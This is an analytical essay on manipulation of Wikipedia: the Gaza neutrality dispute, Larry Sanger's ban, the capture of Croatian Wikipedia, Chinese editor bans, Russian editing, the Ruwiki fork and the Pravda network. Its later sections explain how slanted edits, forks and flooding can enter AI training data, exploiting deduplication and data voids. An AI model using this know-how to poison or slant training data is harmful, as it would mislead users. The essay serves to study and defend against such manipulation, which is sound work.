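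They also disagree about how much dissent should keep a finding out of Wikipedia's voice. The policy calls for attribution when reliable sources seriously conflict, but doesn't define a serious conflict. In December 2025 Wales told GZERO Media (2025) that taking a side would require "nearly unanimity within the community", which editors clearly didn't have on Gaza. This is a strange test for him to choose, because if editors' consensus can't override the policy, it's hard to see why their near-unanimity should show that an article complies with it. A determined minority of editors could also block any statement by continuing to object. Near-unanimity among reliable sources would be a better test. Under that test, a few serious scholars who reject the genocide finding would matter more than a dozen foreign ministries.

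The editors never set a numerical threshold for expert agreement. They accepted a strong majority of the experts they considered relevant, so the outcome depended heavily on who chose the experts. Several critics told the Jewish Journal that academia is biased against Israel and that Wikipedia's sourcing rules carry that bias into its articles. An editor with experience of moderating the topic agreed that most complaints about Wikipedia's bias are about its academic sources, and wished that critics would ask how to change those sources. Honest scholars could do that by publishing better research, but propagandists could also produce sources for editors to cite.

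### Sanger's rival rule

Wikipedia's other co-founder, Larry Sanger, posted his own objection on 4 November 2025. He wrote that the article took "one side in an ongoing dispute" and noted that Israel's government describes its actions as a legitimate military campaign. He and Wales wanted similar changes, but Sanger's standard is much stricter. His early draft of the neutrality policy barred articles from taking any side. Under that rule, the article couldn't keep its current opening while Israel and its supporters disputed it, even if genocide scholars were unanimous.

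In September 2025 Sanger had published "Nine Theses on Wikipedia", an essay that proposed, among other changes, ending anonymity for the site's most powerful volunteer administrators. According to *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026), he has also campaigned against deprecating sources. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026), Sanger argues that editors heavily restrict very few left-wing outlets. Wales replies that the right "tends to have a few more low-quality sources". The number of restricted outlets can't settle this, because more right-wing outlets would be restricted whether editors were biased against them or they made more errors. Settling it would require comparing the outlets' accuracy.

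In May 2026 Sanger proposed WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. A WikiProject is a group of volunteers who work together on a subject or problem. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*, by a long-serving editor, describes the project's aim as changing how Wikipedia represents viewpoints, religions, parties and nationalities. This change would seem to base due weight partly on who holds a view.

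### Why editors banned him

While editors were discussing whether to accept the project, Sanger asked his roughly 90,000 followers on X to support it. Wikipedia calls this canvassing, which means selectively inviting people to a discussion to influence the result. On 22 June 2026 the community banned him. According to the closing note, quoted by 404 Media, editors generally agreed that he had canvassed and was "not here to constructively build the encyclopedia", and many were concerned that he had, in effect, called for people to expose editors' identities. Sanger had made only about 30 edits to the encyclopedia since 2003, according to Beutler Ink's *Breakin' up*.

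Techdirt presents the ban as a case of the rules working. Proposing the project and criticising Wikipedia broke no rule. The canvassing rule exists because people could otherwise win an argument by bringing in a crowd, and because other editors can't easily check what an outside crowd has been told. The second reason is weaker here because Sanger's posts were public, but his followers were not a random sample of people interested in encyclopedias.

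Sanger sees his ban as proof that a faction has captured Wikipedia. In *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show*, he writes that a small clique of "ideologically motivated bullies" controls the site and bans people who don't fall in line. A more careful version of his argument is that if the existing editors lean one way, a rule against recruiting outsiders helps to keep them that way, and the same editors then judge anyone who breaks it. Sanger also had reason to complain about the procedure. Ban discussions are supposed to stay open for at least 72 hours, but editors banned him before then, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*.

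The evidence that he canvassed is strong, and editors on the other side have received the same punishment. In December 2024 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee indefinitely banned two pro-Palestinian editors for canvassing and restricted three more, so Wikipedia probably doesn't enforce its rule against canvassing only against its right-wing critics. His ban is poor evidence either way about whether Wikipedia's editors are politically balanced.

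### Two answers to the same question

AI developers face a version of this dispute whenever a user asks, "Has Israel committed genocide in Gaza?" A model following Wales's rule, with the vague attribution fixed, might answer:

A UN commission of inquiry, Amnesty International and the International Association of Genocide Scholars have concluded that Israel committed genocide in Gaza. Israel denies this and says it was fighting Hamas. Some governments and academics also reject the description. The International Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

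A model following the editors' rule might answer:

> Yes. Israel has committed genocide against Palestinians in Gaza, according to a UN commission of inquiry, Amnesty International, the International Association of Genocide Scholars and a growing number of other experts. Israel denies it and says it was fighting Hamas, and some governments and academics also reject the description. The International Court of Justice has not yet ruled.

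The two answers contain almost the same information, but users who read only the first line would get very different impressions depending on which answer they saw. The choice would also affect later answers. If asked to list this century's genocides, the second model would include Gaza without comment, while the first would leave it out or add a note.

An instruction to "be neutral" or "follow reliable sources" wouldn't settle whether a model should call the events in Gaza a genocide in its own voice or attribute that claim. The specification would have to state whether a government's denial counts as evidence against a finding or only as a position to report. It would also have to name the group whose agreement matters (genocide scholars, international lawyers, courts or some mixture) and state how much dissent within that group requires attribution. It should also state whether "genocide"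 is a factual description that experts can establish or a legal judgment that must be attributed until a court rules.

Developers can test a draft rule on other cases before they adopt it. A rule requiring attribution until the ICJ has ruled would have applied to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar until November 2026, when the court found Myanmar responsible. It would still apply to the Armenian genocide, on which the court has never ruled. Developers can avoid both results by following a strong majority of scholars, but they have to decide who counts as a scholar of the subject and how to notice when the majority changes. Without any rule, the answer may depend on when the developer collected the training data, because a copy of Wikipedia from August 2024 has the attributed opening and one from October 2025 has the outright statement.

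## The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

Croatian Wikipedia is the best-known case of capture on Wikipedia. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the edition and wrote the views of the Croatian far right into its articles on history and politics. Editors who objected to its articles on the Second World War risked being blocked, whereas those who lost the argument over the Gaza article could keep arguing in public.

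The main account is an assessment that the Wikimedia Foundation commissioned from an outside expert and published in June 2021. The expert stayed anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that the expert is a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian with decades of experience analysing organised disinformation. The investigation began in February 2021, after editors had already banned the group's leader. Findings and case studies take up about a third of the assessment's 61 pages.

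Case studies can show how the group worked, but not how much of the encyclopedia it distorted. In 2011, Kubelka and Šoštarić had 24 experts compare 250 pairs of articles from Croatian Wikipedia and the national encyclopedia. The experts judged 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral, compared with 98% of the national encyclopedia's. The group was only beginning to take control then, but an average across many topics is a poor way to detect capture at any stage, because a faction that cares about the Second World War has little reason to rewrite articles on chemistry.

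### How the group gained power and kept it

Croatian Wikipedia split from a shared Serbo-Croatian edition in 2003. Its founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) traces what happened next through 15 interviews, including five with editors of Croatian Wikipedia and four with editors of Serbian Wikipedia.

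The takeover began with appointments. On Wikipedia, a "bureaucrat" is a user who can add or remove administrators. For a while, one member of the new group was practically the only active bureaucrat, so other editors could be promoted only if they had personal ties to his circle. A second leading administrator brought in friendly colleagues, and the group settled its positions in private chats before presenting them to everyone else as already agreed.

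He also put two people in checkuser posts. Checkusers can see technical data such as IP addresses, which helps them catch one person running several accounts. The people who should have investigated the group therefore owed their positions to it. According to a steward (an elected volunteer with powers across all editions), one of the two later fabricated technical data to support a claim of innocence.

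The group also used sockpuppets (extra accounts that let one person pose as several) to rig administrator elections. Its leader, who edited as Kubura, had about 80. Serbian Wikipedia made such rigging harder by requiring voters to have had an active account for at least three months and to have edited recently.

Administrators used blocks against the remaining critics. Croatian Wikipedia had no written blocking policy, so they could choose their own grounds. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Administrators also kept deleting another editor's edits on LGBT subjects over technicalities of language or style. Many people stopped editing, which left fewer to resist the administrators.

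### What happened to the articles

Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the Croatian fascist movement that governed a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945 and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a "concentration and extermination camp". Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as the much lower figures of known Holocaust and Jasenovac deniers, which an editor who looked only at the layout might have mistaken for balance.

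The group could do this because it decided which sources to accept. One of the article's main sources was a book by Vukić, who argued that the Ustaše sent Jews to Jasenovac to save them from Auschwitz. Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, reports that historians found the book full of serious factual errors and falsifications. The book had also received considerable time on national public television and a glowing review in Croatia's most widely read daily. It might have passed a test of prominence alone, so the article needed editors willing to ask whether it was reliable.

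The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* lists other distortions from the assessment:

- Articles claimed that Hitler attacked Poland after Poles had committed genocide against Germans.
- They used the invented term "yugocommunism" for a supposed conspiracy by Yugoslav communists against the Croatian nation.
- They claimed that the European Union had tricked Croatians into joining through propaganda.
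- They relied on far-right news sites to denigrate liberal and left-wing politicians and activists.

The same list includes attempts to introduce "neutral views" into articles on Ustaše leaders involved in mass killings, so the group was using the language of neutrality to serve its purpose.

The assessment found that the administrators downplayed United Nations war crimes convictions of Croatians from the wars of the 1990s. *Wikipedia and Disinformation* (2025), a conference paper, also lists the Homeland War, as Croatians call their part of those wars, among the subjects of biased coverage. The bias was selective, so someone who checked only the articles on Serbian crimes might have missed it. Kharazian and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of articles on Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces massacred Bosniaks in 1995. The Croatian article called the massacre genocide, while an early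 Serbian version downplayed it.

### The neutrality policy stayed in force

The neutrality policy applied to Croatian Wikipedia throughout the takeover, because neutrality is one of the five principles, or "pillars", that apply to every language edition. The assessment described the people who dominated the site as "misaligned" with these pillars.

Croatian Wikipedia lacked rules to limit the people who applied the policy. As late as June 2021, its page on administrators described their role in general terms and listed them, but gave no procedure for reversing their decisions or removing them. It did quote Jimmy Wales's advice against treating administrators as all-powerful. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that the administrators behaved "like medieval lords" and feared only one another.

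The takeover is a reason to expect little from better wording alone. Under the proposed global standard, neutrality is "not negotiable" for every edition, according to The Signpost. That would have given Croatian critics a clearer rule to cite, but the administrators hearing their complaints could still have blocked them.

### Who was behind it

The assessment concluded that the group seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". It compared their articles with the positions of a loose collection of radical right parties and ultra-conservative populist movements. It used "state capture" only as an analogy for an organised group taking over an institution from inside.

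The evidence doesn't support describing the takeover as state editing. Kharazian and colleagues describe a mix of ideological and personal motives, and at least one member of the government was openly hostile to the group that had taken over the site. In September 2013 the education minister, Željko Jovanović, said a minority had "usurped" the right to edit Croatian Wikipedia and told students to use the English edition or other large ones instead.

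### How it ended

The minister gave the warning after a Facebook page started collecting the worst articles and a national newspaper put the story on its front page. The group kept control for another seven years. Editors complained repeatedly through requests for comment on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all editions coordinate, but these discussions didn't fix the problem. The assessment called this failure, and the lack of any other way to resolve such complaints, a "significant weakness" in how the whole movement governs itself.

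In November 2020, editors on Meta-Wiki discussed Kubura's conduct and banned him from all Wikimedia projects. The Record credits the Foundation with the ban, but Smallbones attributes it to the editors' discussion. Evidence of sockpuppets was central to the case. This complaint may have succeeded after years of complaints about bias because proving that one person ran dozens of accounts is much easier than getting outsiders who can't read Croatian to rule on an article about Jasenovac.

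Other members lost their administrator rights in March 2021. The Foundation had done fairly little until then. Smallbones credited the volunteers with trying for ten years "with little help" from it. Jan Eissfeldt, its head of trust and safety, admitted that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

The assessment recommended that Croatian editors rebuild their local governance with outside help, choose administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions, and consider rejoining the Serbo-Croatian edition. It also warned that banned administrators might return under new names. Croatian Wikipedia is still a separate edition. By July 2022 it had basic rules for administrators, but its blocking policy was still a proposal that October. One editor said the new administrators welcomed an article on minority languages in Croatia, which the editor had found impossible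 to write under the old ones.

Recruitment has gone less well. The number of people making at least five edits a month sometimes exceeded 200 between 2020 and early 2022, but it was about 135 in July 2024. That is slightly fewer than in 2014, when the group was in charge.

### Why Serbian Wikipedia escaped

The assessment blamed much of the takeover on the 2003 split. Separate national editions let editors sort themselves by viewpoint, so each edition lost some of the disagreement that normally improves articles. This is plausible, but Serbian and Bosnian Wikipedia came out of the same split and no group took them over completely. A small number of editors can't be the whole explanation either, because the Croatian edition averaged 181 active editors a month, while the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions averaged 44 and 40.

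Kharazian and colleagues argue that capture required three conditions together. The edition had to be worth taking, with a large audience that would respond to national stories. Its leadership had to be closed to newcomers early on, and it had to run on personal relationships instead of formal rules. The two smallest editions did not meet the first condition. They had far fewer readers, and editors described the Serbo-Croatian one as a refuge for people tired of nationalism.

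Serbian Wikipedia was just as attractive a target, but its founders let new editors into the leadership. Anyone who edited for a month could become an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat. Infiltrators might have exploited this openness if the edition hadn't also adopted detailed rules for removing administrators. According to one editor, liberals and right-wingers were about evenly split, so neither side could control the edition alone. Serbia also had a formal Wikimedia chapter, a local non-profit whose legal status and public work brought outside attention.

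This comparison relies on two editions and on people's memories. Much of the account of how their leaderships diverged came from a founder of Serbian Wikipedia, who had an obvious reason to favor his own project. The assessment also noted possible far-right editing on Serbian Wikipedia, so avoiding a full takeover didn't make its articles neutral. Azerbaijani Wikipedia provides some support for the explanation. Its editors reported abusive blocks, sockpuppets and decisions made in private WhatsApp groups, along with revisionist articles about the Armenian genocide.

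### The bans on Chinese-language Wikipedia

On 13 September 2021, three months after the Croatian assessment came out, the Foundation banned seven users of Chinese-language Wikipedia and removed administrator rights from twelve more. The investigation had taken about a year and centred on Wikimedians of Mainland China, a group of roughly 300 editors that the Foundation didn't officially recognise.

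Maggie Dennis, a vice president of the Foundation, said the Foundation had found "infiltration of Wikimedia systems", including positions with access to personal data, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). The Signpost's *News and notes* (2021) reports that the Foundation also suspected "community capture" through organised canvassing in administrator elections, and possible extortion of editors with advanced permissions. In a statement quoted in Overt Defense's *Citing ‘Infiltration and Exploitation’, Wikipedia Bans 7 Chinese Users* (2021), Dennis called the bans a second phase of the work and referred to two affected jurisdictions.

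Editors' physical safety was also at risk. The Signpost reported that some users had been physically harmed. Global Voices' *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (2021) describes screenshots of a mainland chat group in which members discussed reporting Hong Kong editors to the national security police. Anyone in that group with access to editors' IP addresses could do far more harm than a biased administrator on Croatian Wikipedia.

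According to The Next Web's *Why Wikimedia banned seven Chinese based editors for ‘infiltration’* (2021), some of the editors had used their privileges to promote "the aims of China" as they understood them. This does not establish that the Chinese government directed them.

Pro-Beijing editors called the bans "well-calculated suppression" and questioned Wikipedia's neutrality, as ThePrint's *Wikipedia bans Chinese editors, pro-Beijing editors call it ‘well-calculated suppression’* reports. Techyan, one of the seven, told Fast Company Middle East that he had planned a conference talk on how the group had thrived despite government restrictions and without the Foundation's recognition. The Foundation cancelled the talk in July and banned him weeks later.

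Outsiders can't properly judge the dispute over the banned Chinese editors, because the Foundation didn't release details of its evidence. It had a good reason for secrecy if the details could identify people who had complained. But the case also shows a drawback of strong outside intervention, since the Foundation could ban editors on evidence the public never saw. Croatian editors had the opposite problem and spent years without an effective way to appeal.

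### Where else capture could happen

Several of the Croatian conditions could hold for the team at an AI company that writes the model specification and decides how graders should apply it. The team is likely to be small, and it is a valuable target because one decision about wording can affect every answer on a subject. Sockpuppets wouldn't work among paid employees, but a manager who hires and promotes only people with similar politics could produce the same result as the Croatian bureaucrat, perhaps without meaning to. Owners and governments could also press for particular appointments.

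Appeal to outsiders is probably the weakest point, since users can usually complain only to the company that employs the team. They also lack the public edit history that critics of Croatian Wikipedia had.

National framing matters less for a company that sells to many countries and employs people from many of them. It could matter a lot for a model built for one country, or for a national panel that grades news sources. A panel may have only a few members, and capturing it would affect every developer that uses its grades. Publishing the reasons for its grades, setting fixed terms and having a written procedure for removing members would help protect the panel. So would allowing appeals to people the panel's members didn't choose, since the Croatian administrators had appointed their own checkusers.

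The Croatian article on Jasenovac stood out because four other editions called the place an extermination camp. Developers could easily make similar comparisons by asking a model the same question in several languages, or by comparing its answers with those of other companies' models, and then investigating the differences. This would not detect a captured panel if all the companies used its grades, because their models could then be wrong in the same way.

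## Russian editing of Wikipedia and the Ruwiki copy

The group that took over Croatian Wikipedia controlled its administrators. People without that control can still distort an encyclopedia by editing articles as ordinary users, or by copying the whole site and changing the copy. Supporters of Russia's position on Ukraine have done both, while Russian courts and prosecutors have put growing pressure on Wikipedia itself.

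### The blocked editors of the war article

Miller, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Information Warfare and Wikipedia*, looked for signs of organised manipulation in English Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War. Their report came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, and CASM Technology, which builds tools for online research. It grew out of a competition that the US State Department sponsored, so it isn't a disinterested source on Russia, but it openly states the limits of its methods.

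Miller and colleagues started with accounts that Wikipedia had already blocked. By 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, 1,766 users had edited the article 7,905 times. Wikipedia had blocked 89 of them, including three malfunctioning bots, which left 86 accounts to study. It had blocked 41 of these mainly on suspicion of being sockpuppets, and others for abuse, vandalism or repeatedly adding unsourced claims, but none for working for a government.

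The 86 accounts had made 681 edits to the article, adding links to 347 web domains. Analysts checked the domains against two public collections of information about news outlets. If neither covered a domain, they looked for other evidence of its affiliation or judged it by how it presented the war. They found 22 edits that linked to state-sponsored or state-affiliated sites, including those of the Kremlin, the broadcaster RT and the news agency TASS.

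The analysts seem to have defined "state-affiliated" too broadly. Their 37 domains include Ukrinform, which is Ukraine's state news agency, and TheBlaze, a conservative American site. Judging a site by its content also risks calling it state-affiliated only because it agrees with the state.

They then read the 22 edits and found that 16 fitted the Kremlin's narratives. These edits did four kinds of things:

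- They made pro-Western accounts sound less objective, or pro-Kremlin ones more so.
- They added reporting that supported the Kremlin's description of events, or removed reporting that contradicted it.
- They introduced historical background that favoured Russia's case.
- They inserted quotations and press releases from the Kremlin.

Sixteen edits in eight years is a small number for such a prominent article. The true number of slanted edits is almost certainly higher, because someone can slant a paragraph without linking to a state outlet, and a careful editor may never get blocked.

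Miller and colleagues also searched the other pages that the 86 accounts had edited. Of 794,771 edits, 2,421 added links to state-affiliated domains, spread over 667 pages. They suggested that investigators could look next at the pages with the most links. Some of these were unsurprising, such as the article on the 2014 Crimean crisis, with 70 edits. But the page with the most, 243, was a list of traffic collisions, and the article on the Formula One driver Daniel Ricciardo had 19, one more than "Political status of Crimea". State news agencies also report on car crashes and sport, so someone still has to read the edits.

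### Why the edits couldn't be traced to a state

Another of their maps connected editors who had added the same links. They used it to find an unblocked anonymous user whose edit matched a known sockpuppet's almost word for word. This is a good lead, but it has several possible explanations. The same person may have logged out, a colleague may have been working from the same instructions, or a stranger who agreed with the edit may have restored it after someone removed it.

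Miller and colleagues point out that volunteers with strong convictions, paid editors and state employees can make edits that look the same. One of their interviewees described a company that sells edits on Ukrainian Wikipedia and, he alleged, blackmails editors. He knew of no state-backed work by the company but said it would work for anyone who paid. If a government became a client, the edit history wouldn't show it. Another edit described in the interviews added a map showing Crimea as part of Russia to an article on time zones. The interviewee considered this paid editing, but a patriotic Russian could have done it without pay.

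The clearest evidence of state editing comes from internet addresses. Kolomychenko (2026), in *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as “Undesirable?”*, reports that at the start of the full-scale war, users noticed large numbers of edits from addresses belonging to Russian state agencies. This links the edits to the agencies' networks but doesn't show that anyone ordered them, since employees may have acted on their own. People can also disguise their addresses, and anyone running a serious operation would presumably avoid government addresses.

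For *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), Kurek, Budak and Gilbert interviewed experienced editors who maintained English Wikipedia's articles on the Russia-Ukraine war. None of them thought there was conclusive evidence of a state-backed operation, but they had seen newer accounts fill talk pages with personal attacks and more experienced ones twist Wikipedia's policies to help their side. According to a summary by the University of Michigan School of Information, false or biased material in peripheral articles often took longer to find and remove.

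These interviews are less reassuring about patient campaigns than about crude ones. Miller and colleagues describe how a state could support many accounts with no visible connection, have them make useful edits for years, and then use the trust they had earned to win positions of authority. Until that last step, the accounts would look like good volunteers. Editors who suspect such a plan also have reason to keep quiet. One told the researchers that Wikipedia is more likely to punish the accuser than the suspected agent.

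No one could rely on an automated detector without knowing its error rate, which this study can't provide. Miller and colleagues described accounts that Wikipedia had already caught and acknowledge that they didn't compare them with ordinary editors. The comparison matters because there are so many innocent editors. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of the 1,677 users whom Wikipedia hadn't blocked would flag about 84 people, nearly as many as the 86 accounts in the study. There could be far fewer real state agents than that, or none.

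Wikipedia mostly avoids the problem of attribution by judging conduct. Editors can block someone who is "not here to build an encyclopaedia" without establishing who, if anyone, is paying them. AI developers could similarly compare a sentence with the sources without knowing who wrote it. Attribution still matters for judging consensus, because ten editors who agree are much weaker evidence if one office employs them all.

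### How Ruwiki changed what it copied

Attribution is easy for Ruwiki, an online encyclopedia, because its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, openly says that it follows Russian law. Medeyko led Wikimedia RU, the non-profit that supported Russian Wikipedia's volunteers, before launching Ruwiki in 2023 with copies of about 1.9 million Wikipedia articles. "Ruwiki is a Russian organisation, and Russia has its own laws," he told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024). According to the newspaper, Ruwiki regularly removes criticism of the government, reports of torture in prisons and references to "foreign agents", a legal label that the government applies to many of its critics.

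In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) compared the two sites using data from May to September 2023. They took article titles from Russian Wikipedia and looked up each one on Ruwiki. Both sites run on the same software, which gives every version of a page an ID number. If Ruwiki's latest version also appeared in Wikipedia's history, Ruwiki's editors hadn't changed the article. Otherwise, the researchers compared Ruwiki's text with the last version the two sites shared, so that they wouldn't count later changes on Wikipedia as Ruwiki's work.

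Of 1,925,452 articles, 97.3% were plain copies and 0.9% were missing or inaccessible. Ruwiki's editors had changed the other 33,664, or 1.75%. In nearly half of these, they changed only things like formatting, references or images.

The articles that Ruwiki changed attracted 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, or 9.6% counting only those with changes to the text. They were also more contentious, since Wikipedia's editors had reversed edits to them at almost twice the usual rate. Ruwiki had changed 77.5% of articles associated with both Ukraine and Russia. Someone who checked articles at random would still conclude that Ruwiki was almost identical to Wikipedia, because most articles were unchanged.

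The researchers then sorted the changes by type:

| Type of change | Share |
|---|---|
| Moving places from Ukraine to Russia or its proxy "republics" | 24.2% |
| Updating templates, references and geographical labels | 18.2% |
| Labelling cultural and adult topics, including age warnings | 11.8% |
| Changing how articles describe the war | 11.2% |
| Removing notices that told editors to take care | 10.4% |
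| Rewording or removing information about sanctions | 8.2% |
| Adding tags about Russian law to articles on medicines | 5.3% |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

The three types connected with the war make up about 44% of the changes, or roughly 13,000 articles. These proportions are approximate. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, summarized each change, and the researchers grouped similar summaries. The same model then judged whether each summary fitted its group, and after corrections 92% did. The model was therefore fairly consistent, but people might have sorted the changes differently.

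Many of the edits are tiny. Wikipedia placed Zburevsky Kut, a bay in the Dnipro delta, in "Kherson region, Ukraine", while Ruwiki placed it in the "Kherson region of Russia". Wikipedia's article on Vladimir Samokish said he was under international sanctions because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki kept the mention of the sanctions but removed the reason for them. A fact-checker looking for false statements would pass Ruwiki's sentence because it is accurate. Some changes had nothing to do with politics, such as a new broadcast time for a television quiz show.

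Ruwiki's editors also changed the footnotes. The most frequently added sources belonged to the Russian government or to the administrations of occupied territory, and many of the most frequently removed sources were Ukrainian government sites. A reader who follows the links will find documents that support the text, so Ruwiki can look well sourced even though its editors decide in advance which government's documents to accept.

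Paid staff may have done most of the editing on Ruwiki. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that 53% of its edits were made on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% of Russian Wikipedia's. They suggest paid staff as one explanation, but the gap could also arise if Wikipedia's volunteers are spread across more time zones. The timing of edits therefore doesn't show who is being paid, even in an openly organised project like Ruwiki.

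The data cover only Ruwiki's first months, and the researchers couldn't include articles Ruwiki created itself. The number of altered articles is probably higher now.

### How many people read it

Russian Wikipedia has about 45 million monthly users in Russia, according to Kolomychenko. In *«Вопрос достоверности данных становится критическим»* (2026), an interview with the Russian business daily Kommersant, Medeyko discussed Ruwiki's growth to 13 million users. If that is also a monthly figure, Ruwiki's audience is more than a quarter the size of Russian Wikipedia's audience in Russia. If it counts everyone who has ever visited, Ruwiki's monthly audience is much smaller.

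Page views suggest that Ruwiki has a modest audience. Petrov (2026), in *Названа самая популярная статья на "Рувики" в 2026 году*, reports for Russia's state broadcaster that Ruwiki's most popular article, on Cleopatra, had 1,473,929 views between January and mid-October, or roughly 150,000 a month. Belsat (2024) put Russians' visits to Wikipedia as a whole at almost 334 million a month. An opinion piece in The Signpost concluded in June 2025 that Ruwiki had failed to attract readers despite the money spent on it, and in November 2026 Mediazona's *Citation incoming* (2026) still described Russia's state-funded rivals to Wikipedia as largely unsuccessful.

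Ruwiki's own top five also included articles on linguistics, esports, UNESCO sites and Google. People seem to use it, like Wikipedia, mainly for ordinary reference questions, and to come across its account of the war only occasionally.

### Fines and the threat of a ban

Russia's internet regulator has demanded that Wikipedia remove articles on subjects such as the occupation of Bucha, the bombing of Mariupol and individual Russian military units. Search engines in Russia must label Wikipedia as breaking the law. Kolomychenko writes that the Wikimedia Foundation appears to have ignored the demands and refused to pay the resulting fines.

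In November 2026 a Moscow court fined the Foundation again, this time 15.2 million roubles on four counts, according to RIA Novosti's *Суд в Москве назначил штрафы за запрещенную информацию в "Википедии"* (2026). Later that month it imposed another 10.8 million, according to Kommersant's *Суд оштрафовал владельца Wikipedia на 10,8 млн руб. за неудаление контента* (2026). Together these fines come to roughly $325,000 at the exchange rate in August. They put little pressure on the Foundation, which is a large American charity and doesn't pay them.

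The authorities can more easily act against volunteers in Russia. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported that members of Wikimedia RU, some of whom had expected trouble, agreed to dissolve it in December 2023. In 2024 the authorities designated the organisation and its head, Stanislav Kozlovsky, as foreign agents. Kolomychenko says the designations forced Wikimedia RU to close, although its members had already agreed to dissolve it. Volunteers continued to write articles.

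On 19 November 2026, Russia's Prosecutor General's Office said it had warned the Foundation that it could become an "undesirable organisation". The office accused the Foundation of running an information campaign to destabilise Russia but, according to Meduza's *Wikipedia editors in Russia could face prosecution* (2026), didn't specify what it considered destabilising. At the start of December, prosecutors had issued only the warning.

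Designating the Wikimedia Foundation an "undesirable organisation" would allow the Russian authorities to block Wikipedia and to treat volunteering for the Foundation as a crime. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026) explains that donors could get up to five years in prison, and people who organise the Foundation's activities up to six. Reading Wikipedia would remain legal, but sharing a link or a screenshot could lead to prosecution. Russians living abroad would also be at risk.

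The Bell's *Russia invests in a homemade Wikipedia*, written when Ruwiki launched, argued that Russia hadn't blocked Wikipedia because the authorities couldn't block such a popular site without a substitute. Kolomychenko thinks Russia hasn't blocked it because a block would also stop pro-government editing from inside the country. Wikipedia generally doesn't let people edit through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location, so Russians could use one to read the site but not to change it. Both explanations may be true. If Kolomychenko is right, a ban would mean that the government had given up on editing Wikipedia from inside and was relying on Ruwiki to replace it.

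### What a model learns from the two encyclopedias

Slanted edits to Wikipedia reach models through a source that developers trust and can't filter out by domain without losing all of Wikipedia. The edits may also bring in links to Russian state outlets or the pro-Russian Pravda network. A training crawl copies an article as it stands at that moment, so a model can learn from an edit that volunteers remove an hour later. Slanted edits to the main article about the war probably have a negligible effect, because editors watch it closely and models train on thousands of other accounts. Edits to obscure articles are riskier, since errors stay in them longer and fewer other pages contradict them.

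Ruwiki is a form of flooding because it adds a second version of Wikipedia's text and leaves the original unchanged. A developer can exclude it by blocking one site. Otherwise, the outcome may depend on how the training pipeline removes duplicates. A filter that removes only exact copies would delete many of Ruwiki's untouched articles and keep all the altered ones, so altered articles would make up a larger share of what remained. A filter that also removes near-copies would keep only one of the two pages on Zburevsky Kut. The order in which the software processed the files could then determine whether the model learned that the bay is in Ukraine or in Russia.

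If both versions remain in the training data, the model learns two conflicting claims. It has plenty of other sources on Crimea. Zburevsky Kut is closer to a data void, a topic with few trustworthy pages, so one altered page could determine the model's answer. Thousands of Ruwiki's changes concern places, many of them villages in occupied territory about which little else has been written.

The effect could be much larger on a model built in Russia, where a developer might use Ruwiki instead of Wikipedia. Medeyko announced plans in 2023 to train language models on Ruwiki's data, and he has since discussed working with Yandex, Russia's biggest search company. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang and Roberts in which AI systems formed different associations between adjectives and political concepts when trained on a state-regulated encyclopedia instead of Wikipedia. Ruwiki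 already has a built-in AI system, which Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025) found unimpressive and prone to struggle with "inconvenient" questions.

A Russian ban on Wikipedia would make both problems worse. Many of the people who correct Russian Wikipedia might stop because of the risk, which Ruwiki's editors would not face. Slanted edits could then stay in place longer, and crawlers outside Russia could still copy them.

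Ruwiki can still be useful to developers. Its changes record in detail how a project that follows Russian law describes the war, and a model could use them as evidence of that position. To do so, the model would need to keep track of which text came from Ruwiki. It can't do this reliably if it has simply trained on both encyclopedias.

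## The Pravda network and what reaches chatbots

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin sites that copy their news from elsewhere, whereas Ruwiki is a single altered encyclopedia. The network has published millions of pages, and several research groups think its operators want AI models to read them. It is probably the best-documented attempt at flooding. Researchers broadly agree about what the network publishes, but not about how much of it ends up in chatbots' answers.

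### What the network publishes

"Pravda" is Russian for "truth". Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. TigerWeb's owner had previously worked for a firm that built websites for Crimea's Russian-backed government, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst examined the websites and also found links to TigerWeb, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025).

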